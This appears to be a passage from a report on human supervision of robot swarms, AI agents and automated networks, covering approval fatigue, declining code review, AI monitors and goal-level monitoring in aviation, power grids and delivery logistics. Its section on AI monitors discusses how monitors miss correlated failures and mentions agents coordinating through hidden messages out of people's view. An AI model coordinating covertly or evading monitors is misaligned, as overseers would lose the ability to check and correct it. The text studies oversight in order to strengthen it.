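The fan-out formulas assume that robots are independent, as Crandall and Cummings state. Sycara and Lewis drop this assumption and consider a task's command complexity, which is how an operator's effort grows with the number of units. They express it in the notation computer scientists use for the running time of programs.

If an operator marks a search area on a map and the robots divide it among themselves, one order is enough for any number of robots, so the operator's effort is constant, written O(1). If each robot needs its own instructions and does not affect the others, the effort is proportional to the number of robots, written O(*n*), and a second operator can take over half of them. If the robots depend on one another, the effort grows faster than *n*. Sycara and Lewis give the example of two robots pushing a box. When one pushes its corner,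 the box turns, so the operator must direct the other robot to straighten it and then return to the first. A second operator helps much less here, because the two operators would have to coordinate with each other.

A small calculation gives an idea of the difference. Suppose each robot needs a tenth of the operator's time, as in the earlier example. Now suppose that every correction to one robot has a one-in-ten chance of upsetting each of the others, which then needs a correction of its own. Leaving waits aside, the operator's load is:

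| Number of robots | Load if independent | Load if coupled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 22% |
| 4 | 40% | 57% |
| 5 | 50% | 83% |
| 6 | 60% | 120% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

One person could just manage ten independent robots but only five coupled ones. Coupled robots take extra effort to coordinate, called the coordination demand, which Wang and Lewis investigated in experiments published in 2007. Based on that work, Sycara and Lewis think controlling dependent robots is likely to be extremely difficult even in small teams, and they concentrated on the other two kinds of task.

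If robots coordinate themselves, the operator needs to give only one order. But designers then fix most of the group's behaviour in advance. Sycara and Lewis report an experiment in which 32 people helped a simulated swarm collect information that appeared at random places. The participants either selected groups of robots and changed their behaviour or placed beacons that influenced nearby robots. In open spaces, a program written for the task did better than the people. In cluttered and walled spaces, people who selected robots did better than the program, even though they were novices and mostly used only three of the available behaviours. This suggests that a person can still help a swarm when the surroundings differ from those its designers had in mind.

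### One commander and more than 100 robots

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a much larger test, in which a single swarm commander deployed more than 100 ground and aerial robots at once. The test was one team's final field exercise in OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. It took place at an army training site built to resemble a town.

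Adams asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. Physiological sensors also supplied data to an algorithm that combined five components of workload into one estimate. According to Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an interview with Adams, this estimate "frequently" crossed the overload threshold during about ten days of trials and stayed above it for three to five minutes at a time. The peaks usually came in difficult conditions, such as winds of 29 miles per hour. The commander still completed the missions and reported never feeling unable to continue.

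In this exercise, supervising meant launching a mission plan prepared in advance, choosing ready-made "plays" (as in American football), adjusting them to the situation and watching the results. One play could send out many vehicles, so most commands were of Sycara and Lewis's constant kind. Preparing a play raised the workload, but launching the plan hardly changed it. The vehicles were also partly autonomous. One with a low battery could request a replacement and fly back for someone to change the battery.

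The commander was therefore one of several people involved. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, a 2023 paper from another OFFSET team, lists five human roles, including a swarm operator, a swarm health engineer and field support staff. That team's commander made the plan but did not command the swarm directly.

The result is consistent with the fan-out of four to six in the maze studies, because nobody in OFFSET steered a hundred robots one by one. It is good evidence that prepared plays and self-reliant vehicles let one person direct a very large group. It is less clear how far this applies to other people, because Adams and colleagues refer to one commander, while Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* refers to several, all of them trained. Workload estimates also don't show what a commander failed to notice. A few minutes of overload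 do no harm if nothing urgent happens, but a cascade like the Iberian blackout can begin and end in that time.

### AI agents and saturated oversight

AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks in many steps, have brought the same problem into offices. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers. Oversight saturates when the person responsible has no capacity left to respond to further demand.

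Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain how users reach that point. Agents repeatedly ask for permission to continue, and after enough requests people stop looking closely at what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Judging even one request properly may require knowing the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the tools it has used, and agents produce this record faster than anyone can read it. Users therefore spend much of the interaction time recovering context, a burden Olsen and Wood had already identified in switching between robots.

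Mitchell and colleagues also argue that oversight harms overseers, because people who rely on automation for long periods lose the skills they need to notice its mistakes, as Lisanne Bainbridge argued about industrial automation in 1983. The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence concerns other uses of AI, and some of it is preliminary. They propose remedies that include deliberate pauses in an agent's work, rotation of overseers and practice in the underlying task. All of these take time, so a person who oversees agents well will probably oversee fewer of them.

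A robot that needs ten minutes of help stands idle until it gets them, but a hurried person can approve a request in seconds. The approval queue then stays short however heavy the load, while the checks get worse, which is much harder for a manager to see than idle robots.

### Code review at one company

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which colleagues review before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about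 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

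The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. On these figures, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that were merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. The merge rate is almost useless for judging whether review remained effective, because a reviewer who approves everything will merge as much as a careful reviewer of excellent code.

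Reverts are better evidence because they come after the merge, but they depend on somebody noticing the defect. Suppose ten in every hundred changes have a serious defect. If reviewers catch five and developers later revert half of the other five, the revert rate is 2.5%. If reviewers catch only two, eight get through, and the revert rate is still 2.5% if developers notice and revert about 31% of them. That could easily happen in a company where people read less of the code.

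He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes in the two weeks after a merge. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository, but the data did not show whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change. He and colleagues seem right to conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and to acknowledge that their measures could have missed defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code.

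The decline in human review may have done little harm, because people may never have caught many defects at this company, or the AI reviewers may have caught the ones that people used to find. Human review declined for pull requests labelled as AI-authored and for others alike. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the label were as likely as others to get a human review. After allowing for size, they drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. To measure the effect of the decline, the company could plant known defects in some changes and count how many its reviewers catch before the merge.

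Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that across 224 organisations, human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull request. Among developers it classes as fleet operators, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

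On the other hand, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median project merges almost nothing without review. Projects that skip review do so far more often for agents' tests (69%) than for agents' bug fixes (25%), which looks like a deliberate choice about risk. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments than those from people. Some of these results are compatible, because the median can be near zero even if a minority of projects merge many unreviewed changes.

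### Leaving the monitoring to other AI systems

One reply is that people need not watch the agents, because other AI systems can do it and alert a person only when something looks wrong. An AI monitor does not tire, and it can read everything an agent writes as fast as the agent writes it. The company that He and colleagues studied had already handed most of its reviewing to AI systems.

A monitor that flags actions for human review would greatly raise the number of agents one person can oversee, but there would still be a limit. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. The person then gets about 109 alerts, nine of them real, and one harmful action gets through. If the agents take 100,000 actions a day with the same proportion of harmful ones, the person gets about 1,090 alerts. To get back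 to 109 without missing a larger share of the harmful actions, designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.02%. Otherwise the person's work still grows in proportion to the number of agents, and most of the alerts are false, which encourages approval fatigue.

Adding a second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions will together miss 1% if their misses are unrelated, but still 10% if both depend on the same model and miss the same actions. Checking each agent separately repeats the mistake of the engineer who tested twelve coupled controllers one at a time, because failures can arise from the interaction between agents, as Reid and colleagues point out. They also list the possibility that agents will coordinate through hidden messages or communicate in ways people can no longer follow.

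Somebody also has to check the monitor. Reading the actions it has passed is slow when harmful ones are rare. If one passed action in 10,000 is harmful, a person who checks 100 a day will need about 300 days to have a 95% chance of finding one. Planting known failures and counting how many the monitor flags is quicker. A hundred planted failures are enough to distinguish a monitor that catches 90% from one that catches 70%, and the test takes no more work when the monitor covers more agents. But testers can plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of, and the engineers in the *STELLA* report had not foreseen the interactions that made their systems fail.

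## Monitoring goals instead of machine states

A supervisor who cannot watch every subsystem can still monitor whether the subsystems are achieving their goals. In air traffic control, each controller guides the aircraft in one sector of airspace and hands them over to the next. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), in a framework for human oversight, describes how their supervisors follow the overall flow of traffic and look out for emergencies. These supervisors can see that arrivals are backing up without knowing the altitude of every aircraft.

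Monitoring a goal involves three separate checks. For example, the supervisor of a drone carrying blood to a hospital can check which hospital the drone is flying to, whether it will arrive in time, and whether the patient is still there. The drone may be flying on schedule to the hospital its operator entered even though an ambulance has taken the patient somewhere else.

Watching every reading is no safer. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, recall the accident at Three Mile Island, where hundreds of alarms overwhelmed the operators in a very short time. A relief valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water. The operators' goal was to keep the core covered, but none of their many instruments measured the water level there. They judged it from the level in another part of the cooling system, which misled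 them.

### Four layers of goals in one flight

Most systems have goals within goals. Hollnagel and Woods described these in the extended control model (ECOM), which divides control into four feedback loops that run at the same time. From lowest to highest, the loops are tracking, regulating, monitoring and targeting, and an airliner flying to Amsterdam has all four.

Tracking keeps the aircraft on its current settings. The autopilot compares the actual heading with the target heading and moves the control surfaces to correct any difference. A pilot flying by hand does the same with the stick.

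Regulating means choosing those settings. To follow the planned route, the crew or the flight computer selects a new heading at each turn, a lower speed before the approach and the correct flap position for landing. Each selected value becomes a goal for tracking.

In this model, monitoring includes planning. The crew use the weather, the fuel and the state of the runway to work out where the aircraft will be and how it will get there. The resulting route is the goal for regulating.

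Targeting means deciding where the flight should end. The crew consider whether Amsterdam is still the best place to land, what could go wrong there and which other airports they could reach. Their choice is the goal for monitoring.

If a storm closes in on Amsterdam and the crew divert to Brussels, the change passes down through the layers. The crew plan a new route and check the fuel, then select a new heading and altitude, and the autopilot turns the aircraft. Information also passes upwards. A damaged engine may leave the aircraft unable to hold its speed, so the crew select a lower altitude, find that the flight will use more fuel, and look for a nearer airport.

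No layer can check whether its own goal still serves a purpose. An autopilot will hold a heading for Amsterdam just as accurately after the airport has closed, and only someone working at a higher layer can find out that the heading is no longer useful.

### Which goal the automation is pursuing

People often get even the simplest of the three checks wrong. Many automatic systems have several modes, each with its own goal, and the same command can have different effects in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when a person acts on a mistaken belief about which mode the automation is in, and therefore about its goal.

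In January 1992, an Airbus A320 flown by the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The autopilot's two descent modes shared one knob. Entering 33 set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees in one mode and a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute in the other, which is more than three times as steep at approach speed. French investigators thought a mix-up between the modes was one of the most likely explanations. If so, the autopilot flew exactly the descent it was set to fly, and a check on its accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

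A mode can also change what happens when a person does nothing. Cummings and colleagues describe the American Patriot missile system, which launches in semi-automatic mode only if an operator approves, but in automatic mode launches unless the operator objects within about 15 seconds.

With many subsystems, nobody can remember every subsystem's mode, and counting how many are in each mode is not enough. Suppose a supervisor has 200 drones that switch automatically between delivering, returning to charge and waiting for other traffic. A display showing 180, 15 and 5 drones in these modes would look the same if a drone with an urgent delivery had swapped modes with one that should be returning to charge. A more useful display would compare each drone's mode with the mode its plan requires and list only the mismatches. The list could be short even for thousands of drones, but it would be reliable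 only if the plan were correct.

### Whether the goal is being met

A network can fail to meet its goal even when every subsystem meets its own. Suppose an online request needs several services and is on time only if all of them are. Each service is on time 99% of the time, which its own team considers good. If the services run late independently, a request that needs 4 of them is on time 96% of the time (0.99⁴), while one that needs 100 is on time only 37% of the time. For the larger request to be on time 99% of the time, each service could be late only about once in 10,000 requests.

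Coupling changes the result, because services that share equipment tend to be late together:

| Services needed | On time if delays always coincide | On time if delays are independent | On time if delays never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 96% | 96% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 0% |

In the bottom row, each service has the same record in all three cases, so a supervisor with a hundred separate reports of 99% cannot tell whether nearly all requests are on time or none are. To find out, the supervisor must time the requests themselves. An alarm on each service would not help either. On average, one of the hundred services is late for every request, and some of those delays may not matter because the request has time to spare.

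Even a good measure of the goal is useless if it stops working without anyone noticing. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern and midwestern United States and Ontario lost power. In its final report of April 2004, the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced the start of the blackout to northern Ohio and the control room of the utility FirstEnergy.

Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working. It was supposed to warn the operators whenever a line disconnected or a measurement passed its limit. The operators got no warning that the software had failed, and their screens kept showing data, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Because they relied on the alarms to tell them when to look, nobody was monitoring the grid properly after the software failed.

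Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines sagged into trees that had grown too tall, and disconnected. Operators at other companies called to report problems, but FirstEnergy's operators did not realize that their own computers were failing until about 15:42. The company's computer staff had known for some time that servers had failed. They restarted one at 15:08 without checking with the operators that the alarms were working again.

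The regional coordinator should also have noticed. It had a program that regularly estimated the state of the whole grid, but an engineer had switched off the automatic runs to correct an error and forgotten to switch them back on. The program was not fully working again until 16:04. Two minutes later a fourth major line disconnected, and the cascade spread across the region. The task force estimated that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line disconnected might have prevented the spread.

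A common precaution is to have the monitor send a regular signal, so that people notice when the signal stops. This would have revealed that the coordinator's program was not running. But part of a program can keep sending the signal after the rest has stalled. Testing the whole path is safer, for instance by creating a harmless alarm every few minutes and checking that it reaches the operator's screen.

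### Whether it is still the right goal

*Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) uses ECOM to study how airline crews reconsider their goals when something surprising happens. The researchers filmed crews flying in a research simulator and assigned their words and actions to the model's layers. Separately, three industry experts scored each crew by the share of desirable actions it carried out.

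In one experiment, 12 crews approached an airport in a simulated Boeing 747. A change of wind forced them to abandon the landing, the autopilot stopped following the selected heading, and a bird strike disabled one engine and damaged two others. The researchers compared nine of the crews in detail, most of them rated near the top or bottom. After the bird strike, one crew alternated between assessing the engines and acting, then reviewed the result. It carried out five of the seven desirable actions. Another crew discussed the problem at length without acting and managed two. A third, which managed one, acted immediately, assessed little and turned back towards the runway so early that it ran out of time.

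The other experiment tested the choice of destination more directly. Crews left Amsterdam in a simulated Airbus A330 and soon had an overheating engine and a lightning strike that made the automatic thrust control unreliable. A storm was approaching Amsterdam, but the weather at other airports was better. Some crews gathered information early about what would affect the rest of the flight and landed at Brussels. Most of the others returned to Amsterdam. Some of these had concentrated on the engines, the descent and the nearby weather until they were close to the airport, where the bad conditions surprised them again. Others had decided quickly with little information. One crew tried twice to land at Amsterdam before going to Brussels.

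The four crews that chose Brussels early also had the highest scores for anticipation, but the comparison is partly circular because one of the six checklist items gave credit for not landing at Amsterdam. Without that item, they still averaged 4.25 out of 5, against 2.2 for the other five crews. Woltjer and colleagues conclude that crews do better when they move often between layers, instead of planning without acting or acting without reconsidering the plan. The results of both experiments fit this conclusion, but the groups were small and the researchers ran no statistical test. More skilled crews may also have had more time to think about where to land, in which case moving between layers would be partly a result of coping well.

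### Goals in traffic control

Jonas Lundberg and Björn Johansson's Joint Control Framework builds on ECOM and other models, and adds a record of when each step occurs. The analyst marks everything an operator perceives, decides or does as a dot on a chart resembling a musical score. Time runs from left to right, and six lines represent levels of control. The top line is for the operator's view of what kind of situation this is. The lines below it are for the effects the operator wants, the values that show how much is enough, general plans, the way people or machines carry out the plans, and finally physical objects and actions.

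Lundberg, Arvola and Lundin Palmerius (2021), in *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*, applied the framework to a simulated city where two delivery services were about to start from neighbouring hubs. Sixteen seconds into the episode, the operator notices that the services' routes cross. A fast-forward simulation predicts many conflicts between drones, and the operator judges that they justify intervening. The operator puts a zone around each hub that only its own service may enter, then runs the simulation again. The hubs are clear of crossing traffic, but drones still conflict in the space between them. Moving one service to a different altitude solves this, and after 3 minutes and 23 seconds the operator judges the services safe from each other.

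The operator never steers a drone. The second simulation matters most. The zones had achieved what the operator wanted, so an operator who checked only the hubs would have stopped too soon. The researchers ran the episode themselves, so it does not show how quickly or reliably a working controller would do the same.

Air traffic controllers who discussed the design also asked what would happen if an ambulance helicopter landed somewhere other than the hospital. A no-fly zone around the hospital would then keep drones out of the wrong place. The software could report that no drone had entered the zone, but somebody would have to realise that the helicopter was elsewhere.

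In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg used the framework to design a way for automation to ask for help. In their example, the controller sets goals and makes plans, while the automation keeps aircraft apart. Two aircraft are due to pass within five nautical miles of each other, which is too close. The most efficient solution is to turn one to the right, but this would bring it too near the neighbouring sector. A controller could ask the neighbouring controller for permission, but the automation has no authority to do so. It therefore asks its own controller for help in terms of plans and goals, early enough for an answer to be useful and when the controller's workload allows. The researchers scripted the automation's part, so the example illustrates the design but does not test it.

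Lundberg also worked on an assistant for control towers. At some small Swedish airports, one controller handles two airports remotely and may be too busy at one to accept even a simple landing at the other. In *Digital Tower Assistant Functionality and Design*, Lundin Palmerius, Henriksson and colleagues gave five experienced controllers a simulated assistant that could guide such a landing. The controller approves a flight path and the margins around it. The assistant does nothing about small deviations and asks the pilot to correct larger ones. If the aircraft strays further, the assistant directs it into a holding pattern and notifies the controller.

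All five controllers let the assistant handle the whole approach, although some needed several reminders to switch it on. In interviews they said they wanted it to follow known procedures and report its progress, not invent solutions. A person behind the scenes played the assistant, and each controller worked through only two short scenarios, so the study is better evidence of what controllers want from such a system than of whether it would be safe. Their wish for predictability makes sense, because a controller who glances at the screen between other tasks has little time to work out which goal the assistant is pursuing.

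### Deciding what deserves a person's attention

When a supervisor is not watching continuously, a program has to select what to bring to the supervisor's attention. In *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003) describe programs they built to do this for two kinds of team, one made up of hundreds of soldiers, robots and vehicles in army operations and the other of a handful of unmanned vehicles. If the programs had issued an alert for every possible problem, users would soon have ignored them all. The paper cites a children's intensive care unit where 86% of alarms were false.

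Their solution is to distinguish the value of information from the value of an alert. Information is valuable if it helps somebody make a decision. The value of an alert also depends on how disruptive it is and what the person already knows. News of a damaged robot may be useful but not worth an alert while the robot's supervisor is dealing with an attack. Old news may be worth an alert if the supervisor seems to have forgotten it and is about to make a decision that depends on it.

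If a late drone has a one-in-ten chance of causing a problem, and acting now would save 20 minutes of disruption, an alert saves two minutes on average. The alert is worthwhile if it delays the supervisor's other work by one minute, but should wait if the delay would be five minutes because the supervisor is clearing airspace for an ambulance helicopter. In practice, nobody knows these numbers precisely. Wilkins and colleagues instead used rules based on experts' knowledge to sort alerts into a few priority levels, which users could adjust.

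The programs compared events with the team's plan. If a robot is late, the plan shows whether another robot is waiting for it, provided the planners wrote that dependency down. The programs also needed to avoid repetitive alerts, because a robot that falls steadily further behind could set off a new one with every report. The value of the next alert therefore depends on how much the situation has changed since the supervisor last heard about it, not since the program last received a report.

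Some alerts concerned the monitoring itself, such as a loss of incoming data. FirstEnergy's operators needed such an alert. Wilkins and colleagues also point out that a message confirming that everything is going to plan can be valuable, especially when uncertainty is high.

Experts judged fewer than 10% of the programs' alerts to be unwanted. This suggests that the method kept interruptions down, but a program could achieve the same figure while missing many important events. A proper evaluation would also count the important events that produced no alert.

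### What a summary of goals can hide

A serious objection to monitoring goals is that designers choose which goals to display and which events trigger an alert, so a new kind of trouble may show up only in details the supervisor no longer sees. A measure of the goal can also stay normal while trouble builds, as the temperature of Ashby's water bath does while the heater approaches full power. In Spain in 2025, voltages stayed within their limits until shortly before the grid collapsed.

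Cummings and colleagues found signs of this difficulty when they showed military personnel two displays for assigning missiles to missions. The detailed display created too much work. With the graphical display, in which a search program narrowed the options, users felt they could not fully understand the problem. The results were preliminary, and users' impressions do not show which display led to better assignments.

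The usual reply is that users can have both a summary and the details. Wilkins and colleagues let users open any alert to see the information behind it. They also included reporting requirements, because people know things that a program does not. These are instructions to pass on certain information even if it does not threaten the plan. For example, a robot might have to report any fire it sees, whatever its current task. Lundin Palmerius and colleagues similarly recommend showing tower controllers very little by default and letting them ask for more. One controller in their study followed every exchange with the pilot, down to the air pressure readings, while others checked only an occasional number.

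This answers part of the objection. A reporting requirement can cover a broad class of events, but someone still has to think of the class. Being able to inspect the details helps only if something gives the supervisor a reason to look, and looking can be difficult too. *Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains* (Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues, 2024) compared air, sea and rail traffic control and found that operators in all three had trouble shifting from general monitoring to a particular process that needed their attention.

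Supervisors can also inspect details without a specific reason. If a supervisor of 200 subsystems opens one at random every hour, finding a fault that is visible in 20 of them will take ten hours on average, while finding a fault in only one will take 200. Random checks are therefore far too slow to catch a cascade, but they are a reasonable way to find slow, widespread trouble that no goal or alert covers, provided the supervisor still knows what a healthy subsystem looks like.

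## When the priority among goals changes

A network usually has several standing goals, and sometimes meeting one means compromising on another. In air traffic management, according to the magazine HindSight, safety, capacity, cost, the environment and security all interact in decisions ranging from a tower controller's use of a runway to Europe-wide choices about routes. Ranking the goals settles most of these conflicts in advance. The people who control a network also need to be able to change the ranking, so that they can compromise on a different goal.

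Suppose a delivery company has forty automated depots. Every five minutes, the software at each depot decides which vans to send out and by which roads. The company wants parcels to arrive on time, costs to stay low and nobody to get hurt. On an ordinary day the software picks the fastest legal route. When heavy snow is coming, safety has to come before punctuality, so the software should keep vans to the main roads and hold back any that might not get home. In the four-layer model of control, ECOM, the decision to put safety first belongs to targeting, the top layer, and it has no effect until it changes what the depots do.

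### Goals that compete

In *Invisible Trade-offs and Visible Consequences*, Hollnagel writes that people make countless small trade-offs every working day and soon stop noticing them. *The ETTO Principle* (2009) describes a very common one, the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, in which people have to divide their time and effort between preparing an activity and doing it. A worker with twenty minutes to fill a van can spend ten planning the order in which the parcels will come off, or start loading at once and search for parcels at every stop. Nobody can maximise both efficiency and thoroughness, and an activity with too little of either is likely to fail.

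A supervisor who changes the official priority has to take these habits into account. Staff who have spent months finding ways to save five minutes may not become thorough just because the supervisor tells them that safety now comes first.

Hoffman and Woods (2011), in *Beyond Simon's Slice*, count efficiency against thoroughness as one of five trade-offs that limit any system in which people and machines do complex work together:

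| Trade-off | Example |
|---|---|
| Doing best in expected conditions or adapting to unexpected ones | An airport that schedules flights close to its capacity handles more traffic but has little room for disruption |
| Efficient or thorough planning | A dispatcher can send out a rough plan now or a checked one in an hour |
| Relying on one view or reflecting on several | A bed count shows a hospital manager at a glance how full the wards are; asking the nurses who could go home takes longer |
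| Acute or chronic goals | A railway can run every train tonight or close the line to replace a worn rail |
| Concentrated or distributed action | A single dispatcher can stop two ambulances going to the same call; separate stations can respond while the dispatcher is busy |

The airport example comes from *Principle 7. Trade-offs*, a text about air traffic work. In *How Human Adaptive Systems Balance Fundamental Trade-offs*, Woods et al. (2013) treat all five trade-offs as hard limits, though they note that complexity theorists are still looking for a formal account to unify them. Until one exists, the list is most useful as a reminder of what may be lost when priorities change.

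The snow forces a choice between punctuality, which is an acute goal, and safety, which is a chronic one. Late parcels show up in the same day's figures, but a company can neglect safety for years before anyone gets hurt, so somebody usually has to argue for safety.

### When to step in

A driver whose van skids on the first snow will probably know before head office does that the priority should change, but can change only that van's route. The operations manager can change the priority for all forty depots, but has to find out about the snow and judge whether the depots are already coping. Letting several people change the priority saves time, but a unit may then receive conflicting orders, as an airliner's crew did above Überlingen in 2002.

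Many organisations use management by exception, in which subordinates or machines handle normal work and the supervisor steps in only when something unusual happens. Frederick Taylor recommended it to factory managers in 1911. He wanted an assistant to go through the reports first and point out anything unusually good or bad. In the 1990s, planners proposed a similar scheme for air traffic called "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep clear of one another, and controllers would intervene only when necessary.

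Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), asked four air traffic controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot to handle an incident under the proposed rules. The group had mock pages from future handbooks and a picture of a future radar screen, on which two streams of traffic were about to cross. One aircraft's radio and altitude reporting had failed just after its pilot reported starting to climb. Nobody knew its altitude, or whether it would land at the nearest suitable airport or carry on to its home base.

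One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming rush-hour traffic and keep the aircraft five miles apart. Others replied that this would cause a scramble and might space the aircraft twice as far apart as necessary. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have swamped a busy controller with messages. Controllers who took over only the leading aircraft might have steered them into conflict with the uncontrolled aircraft behind. A general warning would have been of little use because nobody could say what the silent aircraft would do. The group agreed on none of these options, and one controller finally asked whether they had to do anything at all.

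Dekker and Woods attribute the deadlock to three choices that depend on one another: when to step in, how many aircraft to take over, and how much authority to take from their pilots. Early on, nobody can tell which aircraft the problem will affect, so an intervention has to cover many and seems unjustified. It reduces capacity, adds to the controllers' work and may meet resistance from pilots who see no reason for it. Later, the controllers know which aircraft matter, but intervening is hard because they have time to instruct only a few, and those few now need detailed instructions.

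Even a correct early decision can look like a mistake. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of heavy snow. Holding the vans back now would make 1,000 parcels late. Waiting would make none late if the snow doesn't come, but 10,000 late if it does, because vans would be stranded. On average, waiting delays 2,000 parcels, so the manager should hold the vans. But four times out of five the snow doesn't come, and the manager seems to have delayed 1,000 parcels for nothing.

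Learning from experience is even harder with aircraft, because an early intervention removes the evidence of whether a conflict would have occurred. Dekker and Woods suggest that controllers may repeat a cycle in which they intervene earlier after a narrow escape, then gradually drift back to waiting until they have another.

An automatic alarm does not remove the dilemma, since somebody has to set its threshold. A low threshold alerts the controller before there is a clear case for acting, while a high one means the controller takes over in the middle of the trouble. Dekker and Woods would prefer automation that keeps reporting how much it is having to do to stay on target. For example, a depot could report that it has had to reroute two vans in the past hour, then five, then twelve.

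They also distinguish an anomaly, which is unexpected behaviour in the process itself, from an exception, which is a judgement that the people or machines responsible are not handling it well or soon won't be. Snow on a depot's roads is an anomaly, but it becomes an exception only if the depot keeps sending vans into it. A sensor can detect the snow, but judging how well the depot is coping is much harder to automate.

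The study was exploratory. It had six people work from still pictures without a time limit, so it cannot show how often controllers would get stuck in practice. Dekker and Woods also claim that no amount of training would remove the dilemma. They base this more on reasoning than on their data, but the reasoning is sound wherever waiting brings more evidence and leaves fewer options. They cite a similar difficulty in the steel industry, where a 1976 report found that supervisors of newly automated plants often let faults grow because they were unsure how stepping in would interfere with the automatic corrections.

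Still, the dilemma is milder if the supervisor can first try something easy and reversible. In another incident that Dekker and Woods studied, controllers found it easier to tell aircraft as a group where not to go than to direct each one.

### How long the old priority lasts

Once the manager has decided to put safety first, the depots have to find out. Suppose the manager can tell them only ten at a time, one group every ten minutes, and the first ten change at once. The others keep making a decision every five minutes under the old priority until their turn comes:

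| Group of ten depots | Wait | Old-priority decisions per depot | Old-priority decisions in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 10 minutes | 2 | 20 |
| Third | 20 minutes | 4 | 40 |
| Fourth | 30 minutes | 6 | 60 |

That makes 120 stale decisions. Eighty depots form eight groups, the last of which waits 70 minutes, and they make 560 stale decisions in total. Doubling the network multiplies the stale decisions by more than four because there are twice as many depots and the average wait rises from 15 minutes to 35. If the snow lasts an hour, the last ten depots will slow their vans after it has stopped. The company could avoid this extra growth by also doubling its capacity to pass on the message. If twenty depots can change at a time, eighty depots make 240 stale decisions, twice as many as forty did.

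Faster messages don't shorten the delay before the first one is sent. If the company takes 15 minutes to notice the snow and another ten to decide, each of the forty depots makes five decisions in those 25 minutes. That is 200 stale decisions, more than the 120 made while the message spreads.

During those 30 minutes the depots also follow different priorities, which can conflict. A depot that is holding vans back may keep receiving parcels from a neighbour that is still prioritising speed. The manager could prevent this by telling every depot to switch at the 30-minute mark, when the last group has heard. But then all forty would follow the old priority for the full half hour and make 240 stale decisions instead of 120.

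A broadcast to all forty depots at once would avoid the 120 stale decisions, but one order may not suit every depot. Suppose it tells them all to hold their vans, but only ten have snow. If the manager releases the other thirty in groups of ten after 10, 20 and 30 minutes, they will have made 120 needlessly cautious decisions. That is as many as before, but these decisions delay parcels instead of leaving vans stuck in snowdrifts. A broadcast is therefore a good choice when changing needlessly does less harm than changing late. A manager who already knows which ten depots have snow can do better by telling only those ten.

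Depots could also pass the message to each other. If the first ten hear at once and every informed depot tells one more every ten minutes, all eighty will know after 30 minutes instead of 70. But the message may change on the way. If nine out of ten retellings preserve its meaning, a message retold three times arrives intact only about 73% of the time. Software that copies the message exactly avoids this, although an exact copy may still be wrong for the depot that receives it.

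A depot that has not heard about the new priority carries on as before, because it has no sign that a message is coming. The manager could broadcast a short warning first, so that depots put off whatever can wait until the details arrive. But some decisions cannot wait, such as where to send a van that is already on a hill road. Designers can also specify in advance what a unit should do when it receives no message. Aviation has such a procedure for aircraft with failed radios, yet the controllers and the pilot in Dekker and Woods's study disagreed about where the silent aircraft would go. Others can rely on a procedure only if they believe the unit will follow it.

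### Acting on a commander's intent

A broadcast can suit local conditions better if it states the purpose and leaves the method to each unit. For example, an order to hold all vans would stop an insulin delivery even on a clear road, whereas an order to keep drivers off dangerous roads and get medicines through where possible lets each depot decide what to do. Armies use a statement of this kind, called the commander's intent, so that subordinates know the purpose of an operation and can act sensibly when the plan no longer fits.

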